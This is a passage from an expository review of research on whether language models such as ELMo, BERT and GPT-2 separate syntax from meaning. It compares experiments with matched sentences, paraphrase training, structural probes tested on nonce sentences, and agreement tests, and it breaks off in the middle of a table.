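To test *f*, Ravfogel and colleagues took 400,000 content words from ordinary Wikipedia sentences that they had not used in training. They found each word's nearest neighbour by cosine distance and checked whether the two words had the same position in automatically parsed trees. One measure was the constituency path, which lists the phrases that contain a word, from smallest to largest. In "They saw the moon with the telescope", the path of "telescope" is noun phrase, prepositional phrase, verb phrase.

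| Shared with the nearest neighbour | Original ELMo vectors | Transformed | Transformed, untrained ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 0.580 | 0.699 | 0.461 |
| Dependency relation of the head | 0.473 | 0.603 | 0.430 |
| Constituency path, two steps | 0.566 | 0.735 | 0.528 |
| Constituency path, three steps | 0.353 | 0.523 | 0.319 |
| Full constituency path | 0.166 | 0.253 | 0.142 |
| Depth in the tree (correlation) | 0.448 | 0.561 | 0.407 |
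| Identical word | 0.736 | 0.284 | 0.680 |

The largest change is the drop in the share of neighbours that are the same word as the query. Before the transformation, this share was nearly three quarters, which also inflated the other scores because many words usually have the same role from one sentence to the next.

The table doesn't give separate scores for neighbours that were different words from the query, but its figures imply a lower limit on how often they shared the query's dependency relation. Even if every identical neighbour shared the relation, different words that shared it must have made up at least 0.699 − 0.284 = 0.415 of all neighbours. Different words made up 0.716 of all neighbours, so at least 58% of them shared the relation. The transformed vectors therefore group different words by role. There is no such limit for the original vectors, because identical words could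 account for every match.

The result is weaker for the whole structure. The share of neighbours with a matching full path rose by about half, but three quarters still had a different path, and identical words could in principle account for all the matches.

The transformation also preserves some meaning that the count of identical words misses. In the printed examples, the nearest neighbour after the transformation is "weapon" for "projectile", "allows" for "lets", and "minister" for "secretary". BERT's replacements often kept part of the original meaning, so training did little to make *f* discard it.

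As a control, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the same kind of transformation on vectors from an ELMo with random weights (last column of the table). The fraction of neighbours sharing a dependency relation was only 0.461. The score of 0.699 therefore depends on what ELMo had learned, not on triplet training alone. But a network that has learned nothing about grammar still reaches about two thirds of that score, presumably because a word's identity is a good clue to its likely role.

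They also repeated the test on the word classes with the most varied roles. They ranked the classes by the entropy of their dependency labels, which is high when a class's words are spread evenly over many roles. Nouns, for instance, can be subjects, objects and more, while numbers nearly always modify a noun. On these harder classes, the score for dependency relations fell from 0.580 to 0.509 for the original vectors but only from 0.699 to 0.671 for the transformed ones. This supports the view that the original vectors' score had depended more on the words. However, the original vectors' other structural scores hardly changed, and they selected whole classes, so the test could still include many individual nouns that are nearly always objects.

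BERT gave similar results, with dependency matches rising from 0.549 to 0.681 and identical words falling from 0.829 to 0.319.

A clustering test showed a smaller improvement. Ravfogel and colleagues projected 15,000 word vectors onto a plane, divided them into clusters and calculated each cluster's purity, the share of words in the cluster that have its most common dependency label.

| Number of clusters | Original | Transformed |
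|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| 20 | 26.8% | 33.4% |
| 40 | 32.6% | 42.1% |
| 80 | 36.4% | 48.0% |

Purity was still below half with 80 clusters, partly because the measure doesn't fit the method's aims. One aim was to treat noun modifiers like "maple" the same way as adjectives. The transformed vectors did group them together, but this lowers purity because their labels differ.

### Learning to parse from a few sentences

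If *f* has discarded mostly irrelevant information, a parser should need fewer annotated sentences to learn from its output. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the same parser on several kinds of input and measured its labelled attachment score (LAS).

| Input to the parser | 50 sentences | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word classes only | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, all 2,048 numbers | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
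| ELMo, the 75 directions with most variation | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ELMo, reduced by a matrix learned with the parser | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| ELMo, transformed by *f* | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The transformed vectors did best at every training size, but their advantage over word classes matters most. With 50 sentences it was only one point, so at that size *f* may have provided little more than word classes, which BERT's replacements had kept constant. With 100 sentences it was five points, which is better evidence that *f* preserves other structure too. The advantage over unmodified ELMo shrank from nine points to one as the training data grew. This makes sense, because *f* can't add information to ELMo's vectors and only makes some of it easier to find. When the scoring ignored link labels, the matrix learned with the parser was slightly better than *f* with 200 or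 more sentences.

### Keeping the meaning and changing the structure

Other researchers have done the reverse and trained on paraphrases, which share a meaning but often differ in structure. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations*, trained a model from scratch that gives every sentence two vectors, one for meaning and one for syntax. A decoder has to reconstruct the sentence from both. They added three training tasks to make the vectors encode different things:

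- For two paraphrases, the model swaps the meaning vectors and still has to reconstruct both sentences. Whatever differs between the paraphrases must then come from the syntax vectors.
- The meaning vectors of paraphrases have to be more similar than those of unrelated sentences.
- The model has to predict the positions of the words with the help of the syntax vector.

They then measured the correlation (in percent) between each vector's similarities and human ratings of similarity in meaning. They also built a simple parser from each vector by finding the nearest sentence of the same length and copying its tree.

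| Version | Ratings: meaning vector | Ratings: syntax vector | Parsing F1: meaning vector | Parsing F1: syntax vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 45.5 | 40.8 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| With the three tasks | 72.3 | 20.1 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| With the three tasks and recurrent networks | 72.9 | 11.3 | 25.3 | 38.8 |

The syntax vector lost most of its information about meaning. Its parsing score rose a lot, though it was still far below the 71.1 that a perfect choice of neighbour would achieve. The meaning vector lost no syntactic information by this measure. Its parsing score stayed at about 25, compared with 19.2 for a random neighbour. Chen and colleagues don't claim that syntax and meaning can be separated completely.

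Their meaning vector also has a serious limitation. The network that produces it averages word vectors, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" get the same meaning vector. The human ratings evidently contain few cases where this matters.

*Disentangling Semantics and Syntax in Sentence Embeddings with Pre-trained Language Models* (Huang, Huang and Chang, 2021) avoided this problem with ParaBART, which builds on BART, an older language model trained to restore damaged text. ParaBART learns to write a paraphrase from a vector for the source sentence and the constituency tree of the desired paraphrase, with the words removed. Since the tree provides the new structure, the vector need not encode the old one. A second network is trained to predict the mix of phrase types in the source sentence from its vector, and ParaBART is penalised when those predictions are accurate.

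| Test of what a classifier can recover | Average BART vector | ParaBART |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two neighbouring words have been swapped | 90.5% | 72.4% |
| Depth of the tree | 47.8% | 33.9% |
| Main phrases of the sentence | 80.1% | 67.2% |

Much of the syntax remains, since guessing would get only 50% on swapped words. Removing some of it helped the model recognise paraphrases with different structures, such as "Is there a reason why we should travel alone?" and "What are some reasons to travel alone?" On a set of such pairs mixed with unrelated ones, accuracy rose from 64.1% for the average BART vector to 72.7%.

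The two strategies divide a sentence's information differently. Training on matched sentences keeps whatever they share, so it can separate a grammatical role from the word that fills it, but it also keeps any meaning that goes with the template. Training on paraphrases can separate a sentence's meaning from its phrasing, except for structure that the paraphrases usually share.

The two methods should treat "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" differently. "Dog" is the subject only in the first sentence, so the transformation of Ravfogel and colleagues should move the two representations of "dog" apart. ParaBART has to preserve the fact that the dog bit the man, because the wordless tree doesn't contain it. For ParaBART, who did what to whom is therefore part of the meaning, even though grammar expresses it. Most English sentences are active, so the subject is usually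 the one who acts, and neither kind of training data often forces a model to distinguish the two.

### Combining both strategies

Researchers can also use both kinds of pair at once. *StyleDistance* (2024) trained vectors for writing style on triplets. The anchor and the positive might be active sentences on different topics, for example. In half of the triplets, the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor, such as its passive version. Ravfogel and colleagues had to search each batch for misleading examples of this kind. *Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning with Syntactically Aligned Negative Samples* uses matched sentences for the opposite purpose, as negatives that teach a model to represent meaning.

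Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied the combined approach to three autoregressive models. They used a linear map Q to turn a sentence's vector h into z = Qh, and divided z into three blocks, for syntax, meaning and everything else. They started from 3,900 pairs of paraphrases and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write one sentence with the same structure for each pair. They then trained Q to place sentences with the same structure close together in the syntax block, and paraphrases close together in the meaning block.

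For the test, they took 627 new sentences and had 70 paraphrases and 70 structural matches written for each. To test syntax, they hid one structural match among the 70 paraphrases and checked how often each block found it. They tested meaning in the opposite way. The selectivity of the syntax block is 1 − b/a, where a is its own success rate on the syntax test and b is that of the meaning block. The table shows the results if only the nearest neighbour counts:

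| Model | Kind of map | Syntax selectivity | Meaning selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Reordering | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| | Rotation | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| | Any invertible map | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Reordering | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| | Any invertible map | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Reordering | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| | Any invertible map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

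Reordering only assigns each number in the vector to a block, and its poor results indicate that these models have no clearly separate sets of neurons for syntax and meaning. But a map that mixes the numbers can separate syntax from meaning fairly well. In GPT-2 XL, searching with the meaning block found the structural match only about 5% as often as searching with the syntax block.

The result calls for caution because selectivity is a ratio, which can be high even if both success rates are low. The sentence vector is also an average over all tokens, so the result concerns whole sentences and doesn't show which word has which role. Structurally matched sentences can also share words and a topic. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting" have "through", "their" and "when" in the same places,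 and both are about what sea animals do with their bodies. A map could match them without representing any syntax tree.

Saha and colleagues trained their method with shuffled labels to check that it can't separate arbitrary categories, but they did this for an image model, not a language model. They also didn't test whether removing a block changes what a language model writes. Their experiment on small recurrent networks trained to judge motion and colour shows why this matters. A single direction predicted each of the two quite well, but removing it changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

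All three language models are small and old by current standards. It is an open question whether a similar map works as well on today's largest models.

There may also be a limit to what any linear map can achieve. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, divided the average vector of word *i* in grammatical class *c* in the same way as Song and Zhong had divided vectors by position and text:

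M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the word, β is the effect of the class, and γ is their interaction, such as whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb. In six language models, α and β were nearly at right angles, so a linear map could remove one and keep the other almost intact. But γ was present in every model, grew from layer to layer and overlapped with both α and β.

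If the same holds for roles such as subject and object, a map that discards the word completely must also remove γ. Removing γ would also remove some of β, because the two share directions, and would lose the information about the class that Houghton and colleagues found in γ but not in β. A map that keeps γ retains traces of the word, which could be one reason Ravfogel and colleagues still found the identical word more than a quarter of the time.

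## Do probes trained on ordinary text still find the structure of nonsense sentences?

Matched sentences can also test a probe trained on ordinary text. Researchers train the probe on annotated sentences, replace the content words in a separate set, and check whether the probe still finds the same trees. If it relies only on structural information in the vectors, its score should stay the same. In practice, scores have fallen by about 3 to 24 points, and such a drop has several possible explanations.

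### How the structural probe finds a tree

Most of these tests use the structural probe or a close relative of it. The structural probe learns a matrix B and predicts the distance between words *i* and *j* as d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖². If T(i, j) is the number of links between the two words in the annotated tree, Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the B that minimises

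Σ (1/n²) Σ |T(i, j) − d(i, j)|

The inner sum covers all pairs of words in a sentence, and the outer sum covers all training sentences. Long sentences have more pairs, so dividing by n², where *n* is the number of words in the sentence, keeps them from dominating the total.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and there is a geometrical reason why it might. In the gardener sentence, "gardener" and "tree" are each one link from "watered" and two links from each other. With plain distances, they would have to lie on opposite sides of "watered" in a straight line, which leaves no place for a third neighbour, such as an adverb. With squared distances, each link can be a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others:

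| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| watered | (0, 0, 0) |
| gardener | (1, 0, 0) |
| tree | (0, 1, 0) |
| green | (0, 1, 1) |

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from "gardener" to "green" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of links between them.

Real vectors don't fit this well, so a program has to turn the predicted distances into a tree. It links the two closest words, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair that the existing links already connect. The result is the minimum spanning tree. Here are some invented predictions for the gardener sentence and for its nonce version, "The square rumour boiled the nervous ladder":

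| Pair | Links in the annotated tree | Original | Nonce version |
|---|---|---|---|
| gardener–watered / rumour–boiled | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| watered–tree / boiled–ladder | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| green–tree / nervous–ladder | 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| watered–green / boiled–nervous | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| gardener–tree / rumour–ladder | 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| gardener–green / rumour–nervous | 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

In the original sentence, the three shortest distances give the three correct links. In the nonce version, the program correctly links "rumour" to "boiled" and "nervous" to "ladder", but then links "boiled" to "nervous" (1.4) instead of "ladder" (1.5). A small error in one distance can therefore make a link wrong. Two of the three links are right, so the UUAS is 67%.

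The other common score, the distance correlation, uses all pairs of words. For each word, it compares the ranking of the other words by predicted distance with their ranking by distance in the annotated tree.

Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on the Penn Treebank and compared the models with several baselines:

| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
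| ELMo, input layer | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| ELMo, input layer plus an untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The models clearly beat the baselines, although their training included no trees. The syntactic information is also fairly compact, since B did no better with more than 64 or 128 rows, while the vectors have 768 or 1,024 numbers. But the scores call for some caution, because linking each word to the next, as in the first row of the table, gets nearly half the links right without any knowledge of the words.

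*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the work, shows why the nearness of words isn't enough to identify a sentence's structure. "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. In the sentence's syntax tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away. The post also notes that a probe shows only whether a model encodes something in a form that this type of probe can extract.

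### Tests with invented words

Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on ordinary English web text and tested them on sentences with invented content words. Both probes learn the same kind of distances, but the perceptron probe is trained only to get the minimum spanning tree right, so its predicted distances can be wrong. Maudslay and Cotterell reported only the distance correlation for the structural probe and only UUAS for the perceptron probe, because those are the scores the probes optimise.

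They tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a masked model with the same architecture as BERT. With the perceptron probe, the three models' scores fell by an average of 15.4 UUAS points. BERT's score fell 11.8 points, from 78.9 to 67.1, so the other two must have fallen by about 17 points on average.

The probes' scores have to be compared with what a probe can score without any syntax. Maudslay and Cotterell therefore included baselines whose word vectors contain nothing about the rest of the sentence, and two baselines that ignore the words altogether. One links each word to the next. The other, the majority tree, uses the most common links in training sentences of the same length.

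By UUAS, BERT still did well on the invented words, scoring 20.4 points above a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with position information. The results look much worse by distance correlation. BERT's lead over the majority tree fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for linking each word to the next.

The correlation leaves less room for a lead over the baseline, because words that are far apart in a sentence are usually far apart in the tree as well. A baseline that uses only word positions can therefore get most of the ranking right. If BERT's lead on this measure halves, that doesn't mean half of its apparent syntactic knowledge was semantic.

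Maudslay and Cotterell conclude only that the probes exploit semantic cues, not that the models lack syntax. They add that even a perfect score on the nonsense sentences would be inconclusive, because trees without directions or labels are a very simplified kind of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 such trees, compared with just over a billion if each link has a direction and one of 36 labels.

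### Tests with real words

Arps, Samih and colleagues probed for constituency trees in 2022, using the versions of the Penn Treebank in which they had replaced a third or two thirds of all tokens. Their probe applies linear classifiers to each pair of neighbouring words. These predict the label of the smallest phrase containing both words, and how much deeper or shallower in the tree that phrase is than the previous pair's. Another classifier predicts whether the first word forms a phrase of its own. Together, these predictions are enough to rebuild the tree.

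Unlike Maudslay and Cotterell, they trained probes on nonsense sentences as well. The scores are F1 for labelled phrases:

| Trained on | Tested on | RoBERTa | BERT | BERT with untrained layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Ordinary text | 82.6 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
| A third replaced | Ordinary text | 80.9 | 77.7 | 49.6 |
| A third replaced | A third replaced | 77.8 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| Two thirds replaced | Ordinary text | 78.3 | 74.6 | 48.0 |
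| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 72.8 | 69.6 | 44.7 |

RoBERTa's score falls by about 10 points from the first row to the last, and the untrained network's falls by almost 7, so RoBERTa's lead shrinks only from 31 points to 28. Most of what RoBERTa had learned about phrases in training was therefore still available to the probe when two thirds of the words were random.

Arps and colleagues used SPUD, their multilingual nonsense treebank, to test labelled dependency trees in five languages. They used DepProbe, which is related to the structural probe but has two matrices. One predicts the distances between words, and the other predicts the label of each word's link to its head. The program builds a tree by starting with the word most likely to be the root, then repeatedly adding the remaining word that is closest to any word already in the tree.

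The probe was trained only on ordinary text. The table shows its labelled attachment score (LAS) on ordinary text and how many points it lost on nonsense sentences. The multilingual models are mBERT, which is masked, and mGPT, which is autoregressive.

| Language | mBERT: LAS | Loss | mGPT: LAS | Loss | mBERT input layer: LAS | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 | 8.3 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 29.9 | 5.9 |
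| English | 67.9 | 4.1 | 52.2 | 6.5 | 33.7 | 3.2 |
| French | 70.4 | 4.3 | 64.0 | 6.7 | 36.9 | 3.2 |
| German | 80.2 | 4.0 | 79.9 | 8.1 | 40.8 | 6.1 |
| Russian | 69.2 | 3.1 | 69.6 | 6.0 | 35.3 | 3.3 |

Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe mostly relies on syntax, since it keeps most of its score on nonsense sentences. Results from mBERT's input layer support this conclusion. The vectors in that layer contain nothing about the surrounding words, yet the probe's score fell about as much there as in the middle layers in every language except Arabic. The probe therefore kept almost all of what it gained from mBERT's use of context, which was more than 30 points in the four European languages.

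In 2025, Chervenak ran Hewitt and Manning's own code on newspaper sentences whose new words were as unrelated as possible, and got a much worse result. BERT's UUAS fell from 0.764 to 0.524 on 500 sentences, and from 0.782 to 0.566 on the 68 sentences whose structure two human raters had confirmed. The drop is almost as large on the confirmed sentences, so sentences with the wrong structure can't be the main cause.

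A score of 0.524 is low, given that Hewitt and Manning got 0.489 on the same treebank just by linking each word to the next. The comparison is rough, because Chervenak's sentences are a filtered selection on which that baseline might score differently. It would have been useful to compute the baseline for those sentences.

### Why the losses differ so much

The English results look like this side by side:

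| Test | Model | New content words | Score | Ordinary | Nonsense | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maudslay and Cotterell | BERT-large | Invented | UUAS, perceptron probe | 78.9 | 67.1 | 11.8 |
| Arps and colleagues | mBERT | Real, same dependency context | LAS, DepProbe | 67.9 | 63.8 | 4.1 |
| Arps and colleagues, looser matching | mBERT | Real, same word class | LAS, DepProbe | 67.9 | 59.2 | 8.7 |
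| Chervenak | BERT | Real, least related of ten candidates | UUAS, structural probe | 76.4 | 52.4 | 24.0 |

The first and last rows come from different probes and different sources of sentences, one from newspapers and the other from the web. Chervenak compares them anyway and takes the larger loss as confirmation that the structural probe depends heavily on semantic relations. Chervenak justifies comparing different probes by saying that Maudslay and Cotterell's results for the two did not differ substantially. But Maudslay and Cotterell never reported UUAS for the structural probe, so their paper doesn't show how much that probe would have lost.

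The middle rows are the only ones that differ solely in the rule for choosing words. When Arps and colleagues matched words only by class, instead of by their full dependency context, the loss more than doubled. Part of the increase probably comes from grammatical errors, such as verbs with objects they can't take. In German the loss rose much less, from 4.0 to 5.2 points. Arps and colleagues suggest that this is because a word's position is a better guide to its role in English than in German.

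The looser rule may also have changed more words. Under the strict rule, SPUD replaced only 38% of English tokens, counting function words and punctuation in the total, and left many verbs unchanged. This is one reason to treat SPUD's small losses as a lower limit on how much a probe depends on the words.

Chervenak's method goes to the other extreme by choosing the least related of ten candidates. This removes associations that random replacement would sometimes leave in place, but it probably also favours rare words, whose vectors may contain less information about their class and usual role. The missing associations, the rare words or both could have caused the large loss.

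Invented words cause a different problem because the model splits them into pieces. Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of a word's pieces, and for this reason they regarded BERT's scores as a lower bound even on ordinary text. The problem must be worse when most content words are invented. It can't explain the largest loss, though, because Chervenak's words were real.

The loss in SPUD also depended on the model, with mGPT losing more than mBERT in every language. This may be because mGPT is autoregressive, so it has to represent each word without access to the words that follow. In ordinary text, those words are often easy to predict. After "The old gardener watered", for example, a model can predict an object that needs water, but the nonsense version gives it little to go on. However, mGPT and mBERT also differ in size, tokens and training text, and the English-only models RoBERTa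 and GPT-2 lost nearly the same amount, 4.0 and 4.6 points.

### What does a loss mean?

A lower score on nonsense has at least three possible explanations:

- **Semantic cues.** The probe learned to link words that go together in meaning, and the nonsense sentences removed that help.
- **Weaker encoding.** The probe does read structure, but the language model represents the structure of odd sentences less clearly.
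- **Unfamiliar data.** The structure is there, but nonsense produces vectors unlike any in the probe's training data, and the learned matrix doesn't suit them.

If the probe used semantic cues, its high scores on ordinary text exaggerated how much syntax the model encodes. But if it scored lower on nonsense only because the data were unfamiliar, the model may encode syntax well, and the fault lies in how researchers trained the probe. Maudslay and Cotterell raise this second possibility and say that a fair test would also train the probe on nonsense, but they had too few invented words to do that.

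The full experiment would train one probe on ordinary text and another on nonsense, then test both on both kinds of text. With invented scores, each explanation in its pure form predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Ordinary → ordinary | Ordinary → nonsense | Nonsense → ordinary | Nonsense → nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic cues | 80 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Weaker encoding | 80 | 65 | 80 | 65 |
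| Unfamiliar data | 80 | 65 | 65 | 80 |

The training text comes before the arrow and the test text after it. A probe trained without semantic cues should do equally well on ordinary and nonsense text, but worse than a probe that can use those cues. If the model encodes nonsense sentences poorly, training the probe on nonsense won't help. If the problem is unfamiliar text, each probe should do best on the kind of text it was trained on.

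Maudslay and Cotterell, Chervenak and the SPUD study trained their probes only on ordinary text, so they cover only the first two columns. Arps, Samih and colleagues cover the other two, but they didn't train a probe on ordinary text and then test it on nonsense. Their three scores for RoBERTa, with two thirds of the words replaced, are 82.6, 78.3 and 72.8.

These scores rule out unfamiliar data as the whole explanation, at least for their probe. The probe trained on nonsense scored 5.5 points lower on nonsense than on ordinary text, even though its training data included no ordinary text. The nonsense sentences must therefore be inherently harder.

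Arps, Samih and colleagues suggest two reasons for this gap. The probe may still have relied on meaning, since a third of the words were unchanged, or some of the sentences may have been ungrammatical. A third possible reason is that the model encodes the structure of nonsense more weakly, but that can't easily explain the whole gap. The untrained network also did 3.3 points worse on nonsense, and its layers had never learned to encode the structure of any sentence. A simpler explanation for those 3.3 points is that many of the new words appear in roles that are unusual for them, which makes the words themselves poorer clues to structure.

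The RoBERTa probe trained on nonsense also scored 4.3 points lower on ordinary text than the one trained on ordinary text. Either the missing semantic cues or the change in the kind of text could explain the drop. The probe had little chance to learn which words go together but still scored 78.3 on ordinary sentences, so most of RoBERTa's original score can't depend on such associations.

SPUD's input-layer results support a similar conclusion. At that layer, a word's vector depends only on the word and its position, so the model can't have encoded the nonsensical sentences less clearly. The probe still lost between 3.2 and 6.1 points on them. It must have been using information about individual words, or about which words belong together, that the replacements removed.

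Chervenak tested whether the probe relies on meaning by comparing types of link. If it does, its performance should drop more on links between two content words than on links between a content word and a function word, and it did (p = 0.041). But this isn't strong evidence, because links to function words should be easier to find whether or not the probe relies on meaning. They have only one new word in them and are often short, like the link between "the" and its noun. Performance also dropped on links to determiners, which Chervenak had not expected.

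Arps, Samih and colleagues also ranked individual neurons by their importance to the probe. Of the top 10% for a probe trained on ordinary text, only 20.7% were also in the top 10% for one trained on text with two thirds replaced. They take this to mean that the second probe focused more on syntax. However, a probe did about as well with only 20 to 30% of the neurons as with all of them, so many different selections of neurons would work. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence for their interpretation unless two probes trained on the same kind of text overlap much more.

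Another way to make the input less strange is to train the language model itself on nonsense text. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) trains separate models on ordinary text and on a Jabberwocky version of it, then compares how well each predicts the kind of text it was trained on. It doesn't test probes, but if a probe were trained on the Jabberwocky model, both the model and the probe would have been trained on the invented words. If the probe still did badly, the strangeness of the words could not be the reason.

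### Distance, depth and predictability

Average scores also don't show which links a probe gets wrong. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, examined this in BERT-large and the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two autoregressive models from 2023. They trained structural probes on ordinary web text, along with polar probes, which use the angle between vectors to identify the type of link. They tested both kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and on 80,000 generated ones.

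The generated sentences use a small shared vocabulary, mostly animals and simple verbs, which makes it possible to vary one property at a time:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Distance between subject and verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves |
| Distance, with other nouns in between | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Depth, with clauses at the end | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |
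| Depth, with clauses in the middle | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |

The distance between words had the largest effect. Accuracy on the link between subject and verb fell by about 40 percentage points when the two were three words apart. Depth also mattered: on links ten levels down in the tree in ordinary text, the probes did no better than distances between the unmodified vectors. But in sentences with clauses in the middle, the innermost subject and verb are next to each other, and the probes found that link more easily than the outer ones, even though it is deeper in the tree.

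Even one extra noun caused errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often attached the verb to "cat", either instead of "mouse" or in addition to it, and got more sentences wrong than right. It made these mistakes more often when the two nouns had the same number, and when the verb was ungrammatical. In four sentences from Hewitt's blog post, BERT-large kept the subject close to its verb despite several nouns in between, but this evidently doesn't hold in general. Here too, the probe made somewhat fewer errors on BERT-large than on the autoregressive models.

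Semantic cues are of little use in these sentences, because either a cat or a mouse can move. The probe needs structure to find the right noun, but it often seems to select the nearest one instead. Probes may fall back on nearness when they lose semantic cues, and this may also have happened in Chervenak's test. Many of the wrong links there went to a neighbour of the correct word, and the overall score was close to what Hewitt and Manning got by linking each word to the next.

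By contrast, a word's predictability made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured predictability by surprisal, which is −log p, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the word in its context. They infer that probes should work better on nonsense than on long or deep links.

This result can be consistent with Chervenak's 24-point loss, because a word can be surprising and still be closely related in meaning to the words around it. In "The gardener watered the begonias", the last word may have high surprisal because a gardener could water many other things. But it is closely related to "watered", so a probe that uses semantic cues would still link the two. The result suggests that surprisal alone isn't a problem for a probe, but it doesn't show that a probe can link words that are unrelated in meaning.

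Diego-Simón and colleagues give several possible reasons for the errors. Most links in the training text connect neighbouring words, so the probe may become biased towards such links. The models may encode syntax in a non-linear way that a single matrix can't capture, or they may not encode it accurately. As a remedy, Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training probes on controlled sentences with more long and deep links. If those sentences were also nonsensical, the same experiment could test whether a probe is still biased towards the nearest word when neither meaning nor its training data favours that word.

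## Do models follow grammar when the words make no sense together?

A probe can show that a model's vectors contain information about structure, but finding out whether the model uses that information requires looking at its predictions. One test is to remove the information and see whether the predictions get worse, as *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) does with BERT. If BERT relies on the word-class information in its vectors, removing it should make BERT worse at choosing the verb in sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay". A simpler test is to leave the model unchanged and have it choose between words in a sentence where only the grammar indicates the right choice.

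### Agreement in nonce sentences

Agreement suits this test because it depends on structure and not on which words are next to each other. In "The girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks", the verb "thinks" is singular to agree with "girl", even though the plural "friends" comes right before it.

Gulordava and colleagues gave recurrent networks the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities the networks assigned to the singular and plural forms of the next word. A network scored a point when it gave the correct form the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. At least three words separated the two words that had to agree. The agreeing words were usually a subject and its verb in English, but also included nouns and adjectives in languages where those agree.

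| Accuracy (%) | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Full network, nonce sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Network with a five-word window, nonce sentences | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Counts of five-word sequences, nonce sentences | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| Always the more frequent form, nonce sentences | 54.1 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 54.0 |

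The full network's accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points on nonsense sentences but stayed well above chance. The counting model, which is close to the kind that Chomsky's statistical argument works against, did about as well as always choosing the more frequent form.

The network with a five-word window is a harder baseline to beat. It came within about three points of the full network in Hebrew and Russian, so most of the score in those languages didn't require keeping track of a distant word. The agreeing words were only 3.6 to 4.5 words apart on average, so the window often included the word that determined the right form. Words between them can also show which form is right. In the Italian for "a useless but at least festive and youthful movie", the adjective "festive" is also singular and is closer to "youthful" than "movie" is. The 16-point gap in English is better evidence of long-distance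 agreement, but the English test came from only 41 original sentences.

Nonsense sentences can be easier than the originals. When two English verbs separated by the first verb's object had to agree, accuracy was 67.5% on the original sentences and 82.5% on the nonsense versions. Some of the originals were ambiguous, such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" could be a noun, and replacing the words removed much of this ambiguity.

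Gulordava and colleagues also showed native speakers the same beginnings of the Italian sentences and asked them to choose between the same two forms. The speakers' accuracy fell 6.1 points, from 94.5% on the original sentences to 88.4% on the nonce ones, while the network's fell 6.6 points. Since native speakers know the grammar and still lose about as much accuracy, a drop of this size doesn't show that a model lacks grammar.

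Some of the errors were reasonable readings of the nonsense. In one sentence, the adjective "pedestrian" followed a phrase meaning "orchard of rules". The correct form was singular, because the adjective modified "orchard" in the original syntax tree. Both people and the network chose the plural, which makes "pedestrian" describe the rules instead.

### When another noun intervenes

The average obscures the effect of attractors, which are nouns that come between the subject and the verb and differ from the subject in grammatical number, like "friends" in the sentence about the girl. In Italian, both people and networks made more errors when there were more attractors, especially on nonce sentences.

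Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, tested this separately for nine sentence structures, with 10,000 nonce sentences for each. They hid the verb and compared the probabilities that BERT gave its singular and plural forms. Whenever a noun came between the subject and the verb, that noun differed from the subject in number.

| What comes between subject and verb | Nonce example | BERT's accuracy |
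|---|---|---|
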